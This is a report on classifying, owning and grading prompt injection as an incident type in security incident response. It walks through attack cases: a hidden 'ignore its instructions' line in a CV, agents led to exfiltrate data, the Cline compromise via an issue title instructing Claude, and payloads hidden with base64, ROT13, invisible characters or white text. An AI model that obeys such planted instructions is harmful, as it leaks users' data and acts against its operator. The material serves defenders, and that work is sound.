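# Prompt injection as an incident type: classification, ownership and severity in security incident response

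## What prompt injection is and how security teams handle incidents

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to an AI system makes it follow instructions its operator did not intend. These systems run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The text can arrive in a chat message, an email, a web page or an uploaded file. The name dates from 2022. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for LLM applications for the third time.

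The ranking rests more on practitioners' judgement than on counted cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported OWASP's concession that prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to counter the attack, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count could also be low because an organisation with no category for an attack cannot count it. Such categories belong to incident response, the routine by which security teams notice, stop and learn from attacks.

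### Why no boundary separates instructions from data

An LLM works on tokens, short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that the software converts to numbers. In a typical application the tokens come from several places. The operator's developers write standing instructions, for example "summarise each document for the claims team". A user types a request. The application then fetches whatever documents the request calls for. Before the model runs, the application joins all of this into a single sequence, and the model estimates

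P(next token | all the tokens so far),

picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. Nothing in that expression records who wrote which part. Applications do insert markers to show where the operator's text stops and the user's begins, but the markers are tokens too. They shift the probabilities and forbid nothing.

Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. The line should be treated as data, but if the model acts on it, the line has become an instruction. David C gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. He wrote it because he kept meeting experienced security professionals who assumed that prompt injection was a new version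 of a problem they already knew how to fix.

The older problem is SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If a web form asks for a surname and the visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the surname early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition is now true of every row, so the database returns every customer. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and fills the slot only after the database has interpreted the command. The database then only compares the visitor's text with surnames, whatever characters it contains.

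An LLM has no equivalent of the slot that a parameterised query reserves for data. David C reviews the main defences researchers are pursuing, which are detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise the operator's instructions, and marking which parts of the prompt are data. He observes that each tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. His forecast, which he does not prove, is that it is "very possible" nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

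He prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with higher privileges than their own into acting for them. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers LLMs "inherently confusable", so he thinks the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging.

Engineers may still be able to build a safe system around an unreliable model, and David C's advice supports this view. He puts most weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. He has less faith in blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant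 reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. The rule is attractive, but it would severely restrict systems meant to read strangers' messages and act on them.

Prompt injection leaves incident teams with residual risk, the risk that remains after defences are in place. A SQL injection flaw in a program can be fixed permanently, but prompt injection attempts will keep arriving and a few will work, so someone has to be ready to handle them. David C recommends logging enough to spot them, potentially including the model's full input and output, and watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

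### The working vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The attacker types the instructions to the system | A visitor tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules and print its confidential instructions |
| Indirect injection | The attacker plants the instructions in an email, document or web page that the system later reads | A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the screening system to approve it |
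| Jailbreak | A prompt by which a user gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid | A user presents a request for forbidden content as a scene in a play |
| Agent | An AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, databases or code execution | A travel assistant compares flights and books one |
| Tool call | A request to use a tool, which the model writes and ordinary software carries out | The model outputs a recipient and a message, and the mail server sends it |
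| Guardrail | A filter or rule that checks what goes into or comes out of a model | A filter stops any reply that contains a bank account number |

Agents and tool calls make prompt injection a serious security matter. A chatbot without tools can at worst produce bad text. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) describes several cases where injection could do more harm. MathGPT was a prototype that solved maths problems by having a model write Python code and then running it. In a direct injection, researchers entered a prompt that made the model write code exposing a secret access key. In a demonstration against Operator, an OpenAI agent that browses the web for its user, instructions hidden in a web page the agent visited directed it to collect private data, such as the user's email from a logged-in session, and send it to an outside site.

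An attacker could exploit the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and mail, by sending an email that the victim didn't have to click. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed it, and OWASP reports that no customers were compromised. A fix like this can close the route by which data would leave, but it does not give the model a way to tell instructions from data.

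The meaning of "jailbreak" has shifted, as old tickets and vendor reports show. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01*, its entry on prompt injection, treated direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. The later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. Blue41, a security project at the Belgian university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as a goal an attacker may have and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others. Blue41's definition suits incident work best. Under the earlier OWASP wording, a customer who typed instructions that made a chatbot hand over other people's records would be recorded as a jailbreaker, and the label would emphasize the model's failure to follow its safety protocols rather than the stolen data.

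### From event to review

The standard American reference on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is any event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, including power failures. An incident is defined more narrowly as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy.

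A stolen password shows how an event can become an incident. A log records that an employee's account has signed in from two distant countries within an hour. This is an event, and monitoring software raises an alert. An analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts and starts the response, then triages the alert by ruling out innocent explanations, such as a remote-access service, and judging how urgent it is. If the facts meet the organisation's written criteria, the analyst declares an incident, and from then on people outside the SOC have duties too.

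The next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, here by locking the account. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind, perhaps a rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address. During recovery, staff restore the employee's account and check that it works normally. They then review how the password got out and what should change.

Earlier editions of the NIST guide drew these stages as a circle of four phases. Nelson and colleagues explain that the circle worked when incidents were fairly rare and teams could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should not have to wait until it ends to draw lessons. Nelson and colleagues therefore rearranged the material under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk.

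| Earlier phase | What happens in it | Functions in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writing policies, assigning roles, listing systems, keeping logs | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Noticing events, triage, declaration | Detect, and the Improvement part of Identify |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Stopping the attack, removing its traces, restoring service | Respond, Recover, and the Improvement part of Identify |
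| Post-incident activity | Review | The Improvement part of Identify |

Govern covers strategy and policy, Identify covers knowing what the organisation has and what threatens it, and Protect covers the safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover mean what their names suggest. Improvement appears in three of the four rows because lessons can now come from any stage. The revision differs from daily practice in one place, because it puts declaring an incident under Detect and triaging incident reports under Respond, whereas a SOC analyst normally does some sorting before declaring anything. This matters little, since Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them.

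The NIST guide also leaves out most of the detail on how to handle particular attacks, on the grounds that it changes too fast for a fixed publication. It recommends that responders sort incidents by type. Its examples are data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service, but the list is open-ended. An organisation that follows the guide can therefore add prompt injection as a type, but it has to write the entry itself.

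### What an incident type decides

In a SOC, an incident's type determines most of what happens in the next few hours. It determines which queue the ticket goes to, and so which team handles it, and who gets a phone call, whether that is an engineer, a lawyer or nobody. It also determines the response deadline and the runbook, the written steps for handling that kind of case (some organisations call it a playbook). Months later, the quarterly report counts the case under its type, and managers set budgets partly from those counts.

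Software often makes the first of these choices without human help. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatically creating and assigning tickets for certain kinds of alert. They also note that criteria set in advance may help responders choose containment steps more easily and quickly, and that these criteria can depend on the incident type. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, makes a similar case for AI systems in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which says that a shared set of incident types improves detection, triage, ownership and playbook design.

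The same process follows when a ticket is given the wrong type. A ticket marked "data quality", the usual label for malformed, garbled or wrong data, goes to data engineers, who will reasonably try to get the file to load. The security team isn't told, no security clock starts, and the attack is left out of the quarterly count. Prompt injection is unusually prone to this error because the attack is written as text, and an encoded payload (attacker's instructions written so that people or filters do not read them as instructions) can look like a damaged file. A team that discards the input as junk loses its best evidence. According to OWASP's incident response guide, investigators of AI incidents have to examine the wording of inputs as well as the system logs and network traffic they are used to.

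A first-class incident type is a category with five parts of its own:

1. a definition, so that two analysts looking at the same case give it the same name;
2. a severity rule, which turns the facts of a case into a grade, or tier;
3. an owner, a named role that answers for the response (many organisations record this in a RACI chart, a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed);
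4. a runbook;
5. a line in reports.

Nelson and colleagues find that most incident response policies include definitions, roles and authorities, guidelines for estimating severity, and performance measures, among other elements. They add that many organisations also write playbooks. Any well-run SOC has all five for ransomware. For prompt injection, a SOC can easily end up with only one or two, typically a definition in a policy document and perhaps a tag in the ticketing system. A tag lets an analyst record the incident type but doesn't require anyone to escalate it.

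### The claims assistant

In a hypothetical example, an insurer runs a claims assistant, an LLM-based agent that reads 3,000 emailed attachments a day, including claim forms, repair estimates, medical letters and scanned receipts. It needs access to policy records to match claims to customers, and it can send email to acknowledge claims and ask for missing documents. The insurer's staff wrote its instructions, but strangers wrote nearly everything else it reads, and anyone with the claims email address can send it more attachments.

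A system's reach is the data it can read and the actions it can take, whether or not an attacker has used them. David C gauges the danger by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the system's tools. For the claims assistant, the worst case is that anyone with an email account could search the insurer's policy records and send messages from the insurer's address. Willison and Bista's rule would remove that danger by cutting off the policy records whenever the assistant opens a stranger's attachment, but it would also stop the assistant from matching claims to customers, which is what the insurer bought it to do. The fictional insurer has kept both tools switched on. When an attachment fails to load properly, as scans and exported files sometimes do, the system opens a data-quality ticket for the data engineers.

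## Defining prompt injection as an incident type

Before the hypothetical insurer can record an attack on its claims assistant, it has to decide where prompt injection belongs in its list of incident types. Suppose a stranger emails a repair estimate containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows the instruction, looks up another customer's policy and emails it to the stranger. This is clearly a "data breach", which is already on the list, but the insurer could still file it in any of three ways. The choice affects which team hears about the attack and whether anyone counts it.

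### Three designs

The simplest design is to make prompt injection a top-level incident type, beside data breach and ransomware. An analyst who selects it starts a response written for this attack, and the quarterly report lists it separately. But the analyst has to choose between "prompt injection" and "data breach" for the stolen policy, and two analysts might choose differently.

Alternatively, the insurer could create a broad type called "AI incident" and make prompt injection a subtype. IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches groups incidents in this way. It treats prompt injection as one type of security incident involving an organisation's AI models or applications, with an average loss of $5.89 million. The average for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data from its answers, is $6.07 million. Bugcrowd, which connects organisations with outside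 researchers who look for flaws, groups vulnerabilities similarly. It files prompt injection under "AI Application Security", then "Large Language Model (LLM) Security", and gives it the top priority grade.

A subtype keeps the main list short, but the parent type can become very broad. OWASP's incident response guide defines an AI incident as any event where an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended, harmful or risk-elevating outcomes. That covers a lending model that discriminates and a self-driving car that crashes, and the people who investigate those cases have little in common with those who investigate a hijacked mailbox. If the insurer's managers see only the totals for top-level types, they won't learn how many of the AI incidents were attacks.

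The least disruptive design is to keep the existing incident types and add a tag for the cause. The analyst files the stolen policy as a data breach and tags prompt injection as the cause. This suits organisations that must use another body's list of incident types. The NIS Cooperation Group, through which EU member states coordinate on cybersecurity, designed its taxonomy only to name incidents and allows organisations to use more specific taxonomies alongside it.

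A tag can only be applied to an existing incident, though. Suppose the attacker first tests the method with an instruction to add a harmless word to the assistant's acknowledgement email. The assistant does so, and nothing is lost. The insurer has no data breach to tag, so it may not record the case, even though the attacker now knows that the assistant follows instructions in attachments.

### The objection that injection is a cause

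The main objection to a separate type is that prompt injection describes how an attack happened, while most incident types describe what the attack did. If the insurer files the stolen policy under both types, one theft adds two to the quarterly total. If it files the theft under one type, the count for the other is too low. The correct total is

cases = injections + data breaches − cases that are both,

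and an organisation that opens separate tickets has no reliable way to find the last term.

Existing lists of incident types already mix causes with effects, which weakens the objection. Of the four example types in the NIST guide, data breach and denial of service are effects, ransomware is the attacker's software, and account takeover is often a step toward something else. When a ransomware gang copies files before encrypting them, the security team already has to choose between ransomware and data breach. Double counting is a good reason to improve the incident record, but it would be odd to exclude prompt injection for a problem that ransomware also has.

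A better reply is to give each record two fields, one for cause and one for effect. There is a well-established precedent in VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which the telecoms company Verizon maintains. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* describes how VERIS separates the actions that affected an organisation's assets from the ways in which the assets were affected. Analysts can enter one or more values under each heading. Four invented cases at the insurer show how two fields would work:

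| Case | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant email a customer's policy to a stranger | Prompt injection, followed | Data breach |
| A thief signs in with an employee's stolen password and copies the same policy | Stolen password | Data breach |
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant add a harmless word to an email | Prompt injection, followed | None found |
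| The assistant reads a hidden instruction and ignores it | Prompt injection, attempt | None |

A manager who asks about data breaches gets two records, and one who asks about prompt injection gets three. The total is still four.

Separate fields for cause and effect solve the counting problem, but analysts often see the effect long before they know the cause. The insurer might learn of the stolen policy from a customer weeks before anyone opens the attachment that caused the theft. The cause field therefore needs the values "unknown" and "suspected", and someone has to revisit it before the case closes. Otherwise the number of recorded injections will partly depend on how many investigations the team finished.

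An attack can also have several causes. Entry 1427 of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw, covers the weakness that prompt injection exploits. According to GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the entry in a public vulnerability database, this weakness can be "primary" or "resultant", meaning it can start a chain of faults or follow from an earlier one. VERIS lets analysts record several causes, but not their order. Verizon has said it is considering adding the sequence of events in a future version 2.0. Meanwhile, a team can record the date of each cause.

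The hardest problem is routing. If the insurer's software assigns tickets by effect alone, the case of the harmless word is assigned to nobody because it has no effect, and the cause field becomes just another tag. The insurer should attach the owner, severity rule and runbook to the cause value "prompt injection", so that selecting it starts a response whatever the effect. If the effect is a data breach, the runbook for breaches starts too, within the same record. This makes prompt injection a first-class type without reducing the count of data breaches. However, two teams may have to work on one case, which a cause tag would have avoided.

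### Where published schemes put prompt injection

An organisation that would rather copy an existing list will find that the lists disagree, sometimes with themselves. CoSAI sorts AI security incidents into five domains "based on the attack vector and impact area", which combines causes and effects in one list. Its executive summary contains a different list, with four headings. The repair estimate that steals a policy fits at least four of the entries:

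| CoSAI list | Heading | Entry | Why the repair estimate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Deployment | Indirect prompt injection | The attacker planted an instruction in material the assistant reads |
| Detailed | Data | Data integrity violations | The attacker tampered with an input to change the outcome |
| Detailed | User interaction | Output manipulation | The crafted input forced a harmful output |
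| Summary | Performance and robustness failures | Adversarial evasion | The crafted input got past the assistant's controls |

Once the policy reaches the stranger, "data leakage" also fits. For triage, CoSAI advises classifying incidents by the detailed list, which rules out adversarial evasion but leaves the rest. The summary's list doesn't include prompt injection. Because CoSAI directs security leaders to the summary and incident responders to the detailed list, a manager and an analyst could end up using different names for the same attack.

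OWASP's guide instead divides the technology into layers. The model layer covers the model's training data and internal structure, the implementation layer covers the code and pipelines around it, and the system layer covers storage and computing. OWASP puts prompt injection in the runtime layer, which covers live inputs and outputs. For each layer, the guide lists signs of an AI compromise separately from signs of an ordinary cyber compromise. At runtime, an assistant unexpectedly revealing confidential data is a sign of an AI compromise, while unauthorised code running on the machine is a sign of an ordinary one.

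These tests help an analyst decide what evidence to look for, but prompt injection can produce both sets of signs. In the MathGPT case, the injected prompt made the model write code, which the application then ran. OWASP attributes the case to a runtime problem combined with an implementation flaw. An analyst who expected only one set of signs might see unauthorised code, conclude it was a conventional break-in and never read the prompt.

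ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, fits the cause field best. It comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051) describes how an adversary may craft prompts that make an LLM act in unintended ways. It notes that this can give the adversary a foothold for later steps, but does not specify what those steps achieve. An organisation can enter AML.T0051 in the cause field and add the subtype for direct or indirect injection.

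General security schemes are useful mainly for the effect field. Teams should check which version they have, because an analyst comparing counts from different years needs to know which version's list each record used. The notes in Verizon's public repository list VERIS 1.3.2 as the latest update and 1.4 as planned, while the Center for Threat-Informed Defense already includes 1.4.0 among the versions it has mapped to other catalogues.

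European response teams have their own common list of incident classes. *Reference Security Incident Taxonomy Task Force*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and a forum for incident response teams (TF-CSIRT), traces the list to a meeting in May 2017, where teams agreed that they urgently needed a fixed reference. The Slovak Ministry of Finance publishes a version that includes "Other" for anything that fits nowhere else, and it treats growth in that class as a sign that the scheme needs revision. A team whose version has no entry for prompt injection could use "Other" temporarily and cite the growth as a reason to add one, though the class would not include attacks that analysts mistake for damaged files.

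### A definition and four questions

None of these schemes settles when an attempted injection becomes an incident. The following definition does, and it keeps to the NIST idea that an incident must harm or imminently threaten security, or break security policy:

A prompt injection incident occurs when an AI system acts on instructions in its input that its operator did not intend it to follow. Such instructions also count as an incident if the system has not acted on them but they are stored where it is likely to read them again.

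The security team records all other attempts as events under the same cause, without declaring an incident. An assistant that reads 3,000 attachments a day could receive many attempts, and declaring an incident for each one would exhaust the team. The team should still count them, because a sudden rise may mean that someone is working on an attack.

"Acts on" includes giving a different answer. If a hidden line makes a recruitment system recommend a candidate, the system has acted on the injection even though it used no tools. But the system's behaviour has to change. When Microsoft (2023) introduced categories for AI vulnerabilities, it defined "command injection" as the ability to inject instructions that make a model deviate from its intended behaviour, and added that being able to inject part of a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. This is sensible, since anyone who can email the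 claims assistant can put text into its prompt.

Definitions differ on whether prompt injection requires intent. MITRE's technique requires an adversary, whereas OWASP accepts that a user may cause a direct injection by accident. Suppose a garage's standard estimate ends with "Please forward a copy to our accounts department", and the insurer's assistant does so. The garage was addressing a human clerk, but the assistant has still followed an instruction that the insurer never intended it to follow. An analyst can't establish the garage's motives in the first hour, so the analyst should handle the case as a suspected injection. If the request proves innocent, the analyst changes the cause to "accidental instruction". The insurer then stops counting the case as an attack but keeps the record, because an attacker could use the same weakness.

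To apply the definition, an analyst answers four questions in order.

| Question | Where to look | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was there a payload? | The message, file or page as it arrived, including hidden text | Look for another cause |
| 2. Did it reach the model? | The full input that the application sent to the model | Record an attempt that failed before reaching the model |
| 3. Did the system follow it? | The model's raw output and the log of tool calls | Record an attempt, unless the payload is stored where the system may read it again |
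| 4. What resulted? | Records opened, messages sent, files or decisions changed | Record a followed injection with no effect found |

The third question needs the most judgement. The claims assistant looks up policies and sends email all day, so a lookup followed by an email does not show that it obeyed the hidden instruction. A match between the payload and the action is much stronger evidence, for example if the hidden text contains the address to which the assistant sent the policy. If the analyst feeds the attachment to the assistant again and it ignores the instruction, it may still have obeyed the first time. CoSAI warns that a model will generally not produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input, and therefore advises preserving the raw output. Where the logs are missing, the analyst should enter "unknown" rather than "no", because missing logs do not show that the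 assistant ignored the instruction.

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a good argument for keeping these records detailed. They note that weaknesses in AI models are often well known, while nobody knows whether attackers exploit them in practice, so the exact exploit is the most informative part of a report. If the insurer knew which wording made its assistant send a policy, it could use that to look for other victims of the same attacker. It would learn very little from a record stating only that LLMs are open to prompt injection.

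### Hard cases

Suppose a customer jailbreaks a shop's chatbot by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a play. The published schemes mostly treat this as prompt injection. MITRE's *Direct*, the ATLAS entry on direct injection, includes misusing a model to generate harmful content, and Bugcrowd gives role-play as an example. The four questions give the same classification, since the customer's message was a payload, it reached the model and the model followed it. The analyst enters direct injection as the cause and forbidden content as the effect. Because the method and the attacker's goal have separate fields, the analyst doesn't have to choose between calling the case a jailbreak and calling it an injection. The security team might pass the case to whoever manages the chatbot's content if only the customer saw the text, but would keep it if the same trick revealed another customer's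 address, because the effect would then be a data breach.

In a clearer case, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy for bereavement fares that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. OWASP describes this as an AI failure, not a traditional cyberattack. Nobody had planted an instruction, so the sequence stops at the first question, and the analyst records hallucination (a false statement generated by the model) as the cause.

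The answer would be less obvious if someone had planted a web page with a false fare policy and the chatbot had repeated it. The cause would then be tampered data, because the page would contain a lie but no instruction. The insurer will often have to make this distinction. A repair estimate that charges for undamaged parts is fraud, while one that contains an instruction for the assistant to approve the claim is prompt injection. If a dishonest claimant puts both in one file, the record needs both causes.

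Experts disagree about whether a researcher's report of a weakness counts as an incident. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that actually or potentially affects an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to certain harms, such as injury or a breach of legal rights. They say the definition includes potential compromises, and therefore vulnerabilities and the results of red teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system. Including these is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the event leads to harm, and they acknowledge that a stricter wording may be desirable.

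A security team does better to keep such reports in a separate vulnerability record, as the classes published by the Slovak Ministry of Finance do with "Vulnerable". If they are counted as incidents, an organisation that invites researchers to test its systems will appear to suffer more attacks than one that discourages testing. Before closing the report, the team should search its logs for signs that anyone used the weakness earlier. If the team finds a payload that the system followed, it opens an incident and links the two records.

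Stored payloads are the reason for the second sentence of the definition. Many assistants have a memory, which holds notes from one session to the next. MITRE's *Triggered*, the ATLAS entry on injections that a later action or event sets off, notes that the malicious prompt may already be in the victim's environment. Suppose an analyst finds a payload in an assistant's memory before it has caused any harm. If the assistant saved the text because it followed an instruction in the payload, the case is a followed injection with no effect so far. If the application saves every document automatically, the assistant has not followed any instruction yet. The payload could still take effect the next time the assistant opens its notes, so the threat is imminent and the analyst should declare an incident.

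If an agent attacks another organisation and nobody planted an instruction, the analyst stops at the first question, as in the Air Canada case, and records the agent's own behaviour as the cause.

### The Cline compromise in both fields

A case from February 2026 shows how much the two fields can differ. Cline is an AI coding assistant whose developers publish a command-line version through npm, a public registry of software packages. They keep the source code on GitHub, where users report bugs by opening "issues". According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the developers added an automated job on 21 December 2025 in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read and sorted each new issue. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that hosted the job.

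An attacker could therefore write instructions in the title of an issue and have Claude carry them out. The sorting job could not publish software, but it shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. Rizwan explains that an attacker running commands in the sorting job could fill the cache past 10 gigabytes, causing GitHub to delete the genuine files, and then plant replacements. The nightly job would load the replacements and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

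According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), any attacker with a GitHub account could exploit the weakness. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported it privately on 1 January 2026, but nobody at Cline dealt with the report until he published it on 9 February. The developers then removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials, but they deleted the wrong npm token (the secret that authorises publishing) and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the package, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the computers of people who had not asked for it. Version 2.3.0 remained the current version for about eight hours.

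The effect field is easy to complete because Cline confirms an unauthorised release, which is a supply-chain compromise (an attack that reaches its victims through software they trust). Rizwan reports that the package contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data.

The cause is less certain. Rizwan presents the injection weakness as the explanation for the incident but never states outright that the intruder used it. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes an unknown actor who "reportedly exploited prompt injection". The most direct evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an outside investigation that Michael Bargury carried out with the help of an AI tool. He recovered a deleted GitHub issue from a public archive. Someone had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. Its title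 was an instruction for Claude to install a package from the attacker's copy of Cline's code. About five minutes later, the issue was closed under the new title "user error".

Bargury attributes the theft of the credentials to this issue with high confidence. The recovered title establishes that a payload arrived, and the sorting job existed to put such titles in front of Claude. That Claude obeyed is a strong inference from the attacker's code and the later release, without a log of Claude's run to confirm it. The weakness had also been open to everyone since December, so a different intruder could in principle have taken the token. A careful record would keep these degrees of certainty apart:

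| Date in 2026 | Field | Entry | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Cause | Indirect prompt injection through the title of an issue | Probable |
| After 28 January | Cause | Planted cache files and theft of the npm token | Probable |
| 9 February | Cause | Failure to revoke the exposed token | Confirmed |
| 17 February | Effect | Unauthorised release of version 2.3.0 | Confirmed |

The official notice to users, GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), records much less. It describes the release and how to remove it, rates the severity as low and does not mention prompt injection. Its field for the underlying weakness, where CWE-1427 would go, is empty. This is defensible in a notice meant to help people clean their computers, since the remedy is the same whatever the cause. But anyone who searched the database's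 weakness field for prompt injection would miss the case. The same is likely to happen wherever an organisation makes the cause field optional.

The definition above also affects when an incident is considered to have begun. The AI Incident Database dates this one to 17 February, when the effect appeared. Under the definition, it probably began on 28 January, while Khan's report was still unanswered. If Cline's developers had recognised the issue as an attack that day, they would have had 20 days to revoke the token before anyone used it.

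## Recognising encoded attacks filed as data-quality issues

The attack on Cline probably began with a GitHub issue that someone closed as "user error". An encoded attack on the hypothetical insurer could go unnoticed in a similar way, because the four questions that identify a prompt injection only help if the file reaches a security analyst.

### What encoded instructions look like

OWASP's incident response guide names two encodings that attackers use to hide instructions, base64 and ROT13. Base64 writes every three bytes of data as four characters from a set of 64 letters, digits and symbols, so "claim" becomes `Y2xhaW0=`. Encoded text is about a third longer than the original, has no spaces and often ends in one or two equals signs. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "claim" becomes "pynvz". Spaces and punctuation stay in place, so the result looks like a sentence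 in an unknown language. Neither method uses a secret key, so anyone who recognises the encoding can reverse it.

Base64 is also easy to dismiss because email programs routinely use it to carry attachments. The receiving program normally turns it back into a file, but when that fails, a block of base64 ends up in the text. A data engineer who works with emailed documents has probably seen this fault many times and can reasonably assume that the next block is another example. However, a language model can often decode short passages of base64 without being asked, because its training text contained so much of it.

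Other methods rely on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Some Unicode characters are invisible, including a range that mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. An attacker can write a whole sentence in this range without anything appearing on screen, a technique known as ASCII smuggling. Other methods use look-alike characters. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different number, so a search for a word in Latin letters will miss a copy that contains the Cyrillic one. Both kinds of character have legitimate uses. Persian text needs some invisible characters to display properly, and the emoji for the Scottish flag contains several from the range used for ASCII smuggling.

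An attacker can also leave the instructions in plain language and hide them with formatting. Cisco lists white text on a white background, text embedded in images, and comments in a web page's code, which a model can read but a human reviewer would miss. Microsoft's post on detecting prompt abuse describes a finance analyst who clicks a link to a news article, in which an attacker has put an instruction after the # sign. Browsers do not send that part of a link to the website, so the website's logs would not show the instruction. The analyst's summarising tool, however, copies the whole link into the model's input, where the instruction can bias the summary.

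| Method | What the parser (the software that extracts text) returns | What a data engineer is likely to suspect | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 or a simple cipher | A long run of letters and digits, or words in no known language | An attachment that the mail software failed to decode | Text that it may be able to decode |
| Invisible characters | More characters than the visible words account for, sometimes displayed as empty boxes | A file saved in the wrong character set | Tokens that may spell out an instruction |
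| Look-alike characters | Normal-looking words that fail a search or spell-check | A scanning or copying error | Words close enough to the originals to understand |
| White text or hidden comments | Ordinary text, often without its colour or position | Leftovers from a template | Ordinary text |
| Text in an image | Little or no text | A poor scan | The words in the image, if the system can read images |

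Filters that look for known phrases often miss the same phrases in encoded form. White text and hidden comments usually load without error, so they are unlikely to produce a data ticket. The methods in the first three rows are more likely to be misfiled because they look like faults that data engineers routinely repair.

### How an attack becomes a data ticket

Suppose that one day 14 of the fictional insurer's 3,000 attachments contain instructions in base64. The claims assistant ignores 12 of them and follows 2. It looks up the records of 212 customers and emails them to an outside address. The insurer's software passes the text of each attachment to the assistant immediately and checks its quality a few minutes later, so the records have gone before anyone hears of a problem. The response then goes as follows:

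1. The quality check finds long strings in 14 files that match no dictionary, and the data team opens a ticket for "garbled text".
2. A data engineer opens a few of the files and sees what looks like a familiar email fault.
3. The engineer writes a short script to delete the strings and runs it on all 14 files.
4. The script saves each cleaned file over the original.
5. The cleaned files load correctly, and the engineer closes the ticket.

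The engineer has done the job competently. The data team's form has fields for which files failed and how the engineer repaired them, but not for severity, and nobody asks a lawyer whether the insurer must tell the 212 customers. The security team has no record of the case. If a customer complains weeks later, the team will probably record a data breach with an unknown cause, and an analyst who opens the 14 files will find nothing wrong with them. The payloads may survive on the mail server or in a log of the model's inputs, if the insurer keeps these, but someone would have to think to look there.

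Other repairs could make the attack worse. If the engineer decodes the strings instead of deleting them and then reloads the files, the assistant receives the same instructions in plain English. If the engineer blames the mail software and reloads the original files, the assistant reads all 14 payloads again. It might follow some of the 12 it ignored the first time, so a payload in a queue for reprocessing counts as an incident even if the assistant has not acted on it.

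Documented cases of an organisation closing a real prompt injection as a data fault are hard to find, so the claim that this happens rests on inference from how organisations route tickets. Microsoft's post offers some indirect support, warning that manipulative wording can leave "no obvious trace" and that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging. That shows how an attack could stay hidden, but not that data teams are closing the tickets. The lack of published cases is weak evidence against the claim, since an organisation that misfiled an attack would have nothing to publish. An organisation can check its own practice by reviewing a sample of closed data tickets.

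### Where published guidance helps and where it stops

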